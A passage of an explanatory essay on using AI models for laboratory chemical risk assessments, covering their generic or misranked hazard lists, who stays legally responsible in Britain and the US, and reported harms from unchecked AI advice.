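Asking the model to list the most serious hazards first would help a busy reader only if the model rates severity accurately. On LABSHIELD, GPT-5.2 underrated the risk of a third of the tasks at the two highest risk levels. A reader who stopped halfway down such a list could miss a danger the model had listed but ranked too low.

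### Drafts of risk assessments

Safety professionals started discussing AI-written risk assessments within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, one member of the American Chemical Society safety division's mailing list complained that ChatGPT's answers were generalized warnings that "smack of SDS boilerplate" (the standard text of safety data sheets). Stuart (2022), in *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety*, replied that a chatbot could not be expected to write a professional risk assessment, but a well-informed one could be a starting point.

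People still complain that AI models give generic answers. The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025) describes how the chemical engineering department asked ChatGPT to assess a simple hypothetical experiment with hydrochloric acid. With no other context, ChatGPT wrote an assessment for a secondary school and gave the location as "School Science Laboratory". The department's safety manager, Jessica Fitzgibbon, said that a risk assessment has to be specific and that a model can't discuss research nobody has done before.

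One prompt without any context doesn't justify the article's title. Nobody could write a good assessment without knowing the room, the quantities and the people involved, and a fairer test would have included those details. New research also involves many familiar chemicals and instruments, whose hazards a model may identify correctly. Fitzgibbon's objection is stronger where the novelty itself creates the danger, for example when two substances that are safe to handle separately have never been combined.

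The department does see potential in AI for making safety information easier to find, and researchers are building tools to do this. The autumn meeting programme of the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety (2026) includes a presentation on a chatbot for assessing chemical hazards and finding safer alternatives. The chatbot uses GraphRAG, which retrieves information by searching a network of linked facts.

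Some managers prefer to have AI review risk assessments that people have written. NEBOSH's *AI*, an article from a British body that awards safety qualifications, describes Lucian D'Arco, a safety manager responsible for 700 workers in 42 trades on a construction project in Norway. D'Arco has many long assessments to review and considers the technology revolutionary. He is only one manager, working outside the laboratory, and the article is based on interviews with early adopters, who are more likely than most to be pleased. But reviewing is a sensible use for a model, because the person who wrote the assessment has already had to think about the hazards.

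### Who stays responsible

In Britain, people and their employers remain responsible for safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that existing health and safety law covers AI and that employers must assess the risks of any AI use that affects safety at work. Its statement on AI has no specific rule on AI-written risk assessments, but HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

The law firm Ashfords concludes in *AI and health and safety* that AI can't replace human oversight, because employers must appoint a competent person to help them manage health and safety. The firm also notes that people can adjust an assessment on the spot when conditions change, whereas an AI system might need retraining or manual intervention.

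Universities apply a similar test to individual experiments. The University of Bath's *Using hazardous substances safely* requires a competent person to complete the risk assessment for a hazardous substance. That person needs adequate knowledge, training and expertise, including an understanding of why precautions can fail. This doesn't prevent a researcher from starting with a model's draft, but a researcher who can't explain why the draft recommends a particular kind of ventilation wouldn't meet the requirement, however good the draft.

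An employer who relied on AI might also have to defend that decision in court. The British Safety Council's *AI in the workplace* asks whether relying on AI would satisfy the legal defence that the employer did everything reasonably practicable. The answer would depend on the case, but an employer who had used an AI's list of hazards without checking it would probably find the defence harder to make, because published tests show that models miss hazards.

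American institutions also assign responsibility to named people. Syracuse University's *Interim Research Laboratory Safety and Accountability Policy* makes the principal investigator, the faculty member who leads a laboratory, accountable for its immediate and continuing safety. At Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, management must authorise all work before it starts, and the safety division must also agree to work with higher hazards. The rule covers short-term and unusual work too, so a change that a model suggested mid-project would need review if it went beyond what managers had approved.

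These procedures can assign responsibility without mentioning AI, but they are less helpful on practical questions, such as whether a researcher must disclose that a model wrote the hazard list. A supervisor who knew this might read the list differently. The American Chemical Society requires authors in its journals to describe how they used AI and holds them responsible for the accuracy of what the AI produced, according to Enago's *American Chemical Society AI Guidelines*. The society doesn't seem to have published a similar rule for risk assessments.

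Lab Manager reports that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research agency, has published guidance on managing AI risks at work using ordinary occupational safety methods. The magazine discloses that generative AI helped write that article. Gaulin's *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making*, in the same magazine, responds to LabSafety Bench by advising laboratory managers to treat AI as an assistive tool and not as a decision authority.

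That advice is sound, but a signature alone doesn't limit the model to an assisting role. A supervisor with 30 assessments to approve by Friday may sign them all after a glance, and would then be legally responsible for decisions that the model had in practice made.

### Accidents linked to AI advice

No published report seems to describe a laboratory accident caused by a model's advice. The closest chemical case happened in a rented home. 四川观察's *男子借助AI买高危化学品炼金* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a man in Huangshi who tried to refine gold after its price rose. He learned the principle from short videos and used AI to draw up a shopping list and a sequence of steps. Police came after smoke and a pungent smell alarmed the neighbours, and found a makeshift workshop in the home.

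The case shows an AI model helping an untrained person organise dangerous work in an unsuitable place, with no supervisor to stop it. The report doesn't say that the model gave him incorrect instructions. He had decided to refine gold before he consulted the model, and he might have tried without it.

Unchecked AI advice has caused harm outside the laboratory. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* describes a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, who destroyed his sesame seedlings by following a chatbot's advice on weeds without verifying it. In Bored Panda's *The First Documented Case Of ChatGPT Poisoning* (2026), a 60-year-old man reportedly replaced the chloride in his diet with toxic bromide on ChatGPT's advice and was hospitalized. Neither case shows how often such advice is wrong, but an expert would probably have stopped both harmful suggestions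 before anyone acted on them.

AI can also distort the investigation of an accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1645* concerns a lawsuit over a 2020 industrial explosion in Houston that killed three people. A company's expert witness reportedly prompted ChatGPT to show that the company was "0% at fault" and then used it to produce much of a report. A researcher could similarly ask a model to justify an experimental plan instead of asking it to find the plan's hazards. A supervisor who saw only the finished document could not tell which request the researcher had made.

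The lack of recorded laboratory cases is weak evidence that models are safe, because many accidents are never recorded. *Worst laboratory accidents* (2023), an article in the student newspaper The Mancunion, cites a review which found that 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had been in an accident or got hurt without telling a supervisor. Even when someone reports an accident, the investigator may not ask whether a model helped plan the work, and the person involved may not want to mention it.

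Better reporting could fill some of this gap. HSE plans to consult the public on changes to Britain's rules for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences, and on what people want from a digital reporting service. Adding a question about whether anyone had used AI to plan or check the work would give investigators a first count of reported incidents involving AI. To turn that count into an accident rate, they would also need to know how often laboratories use AI for work that ends safely.
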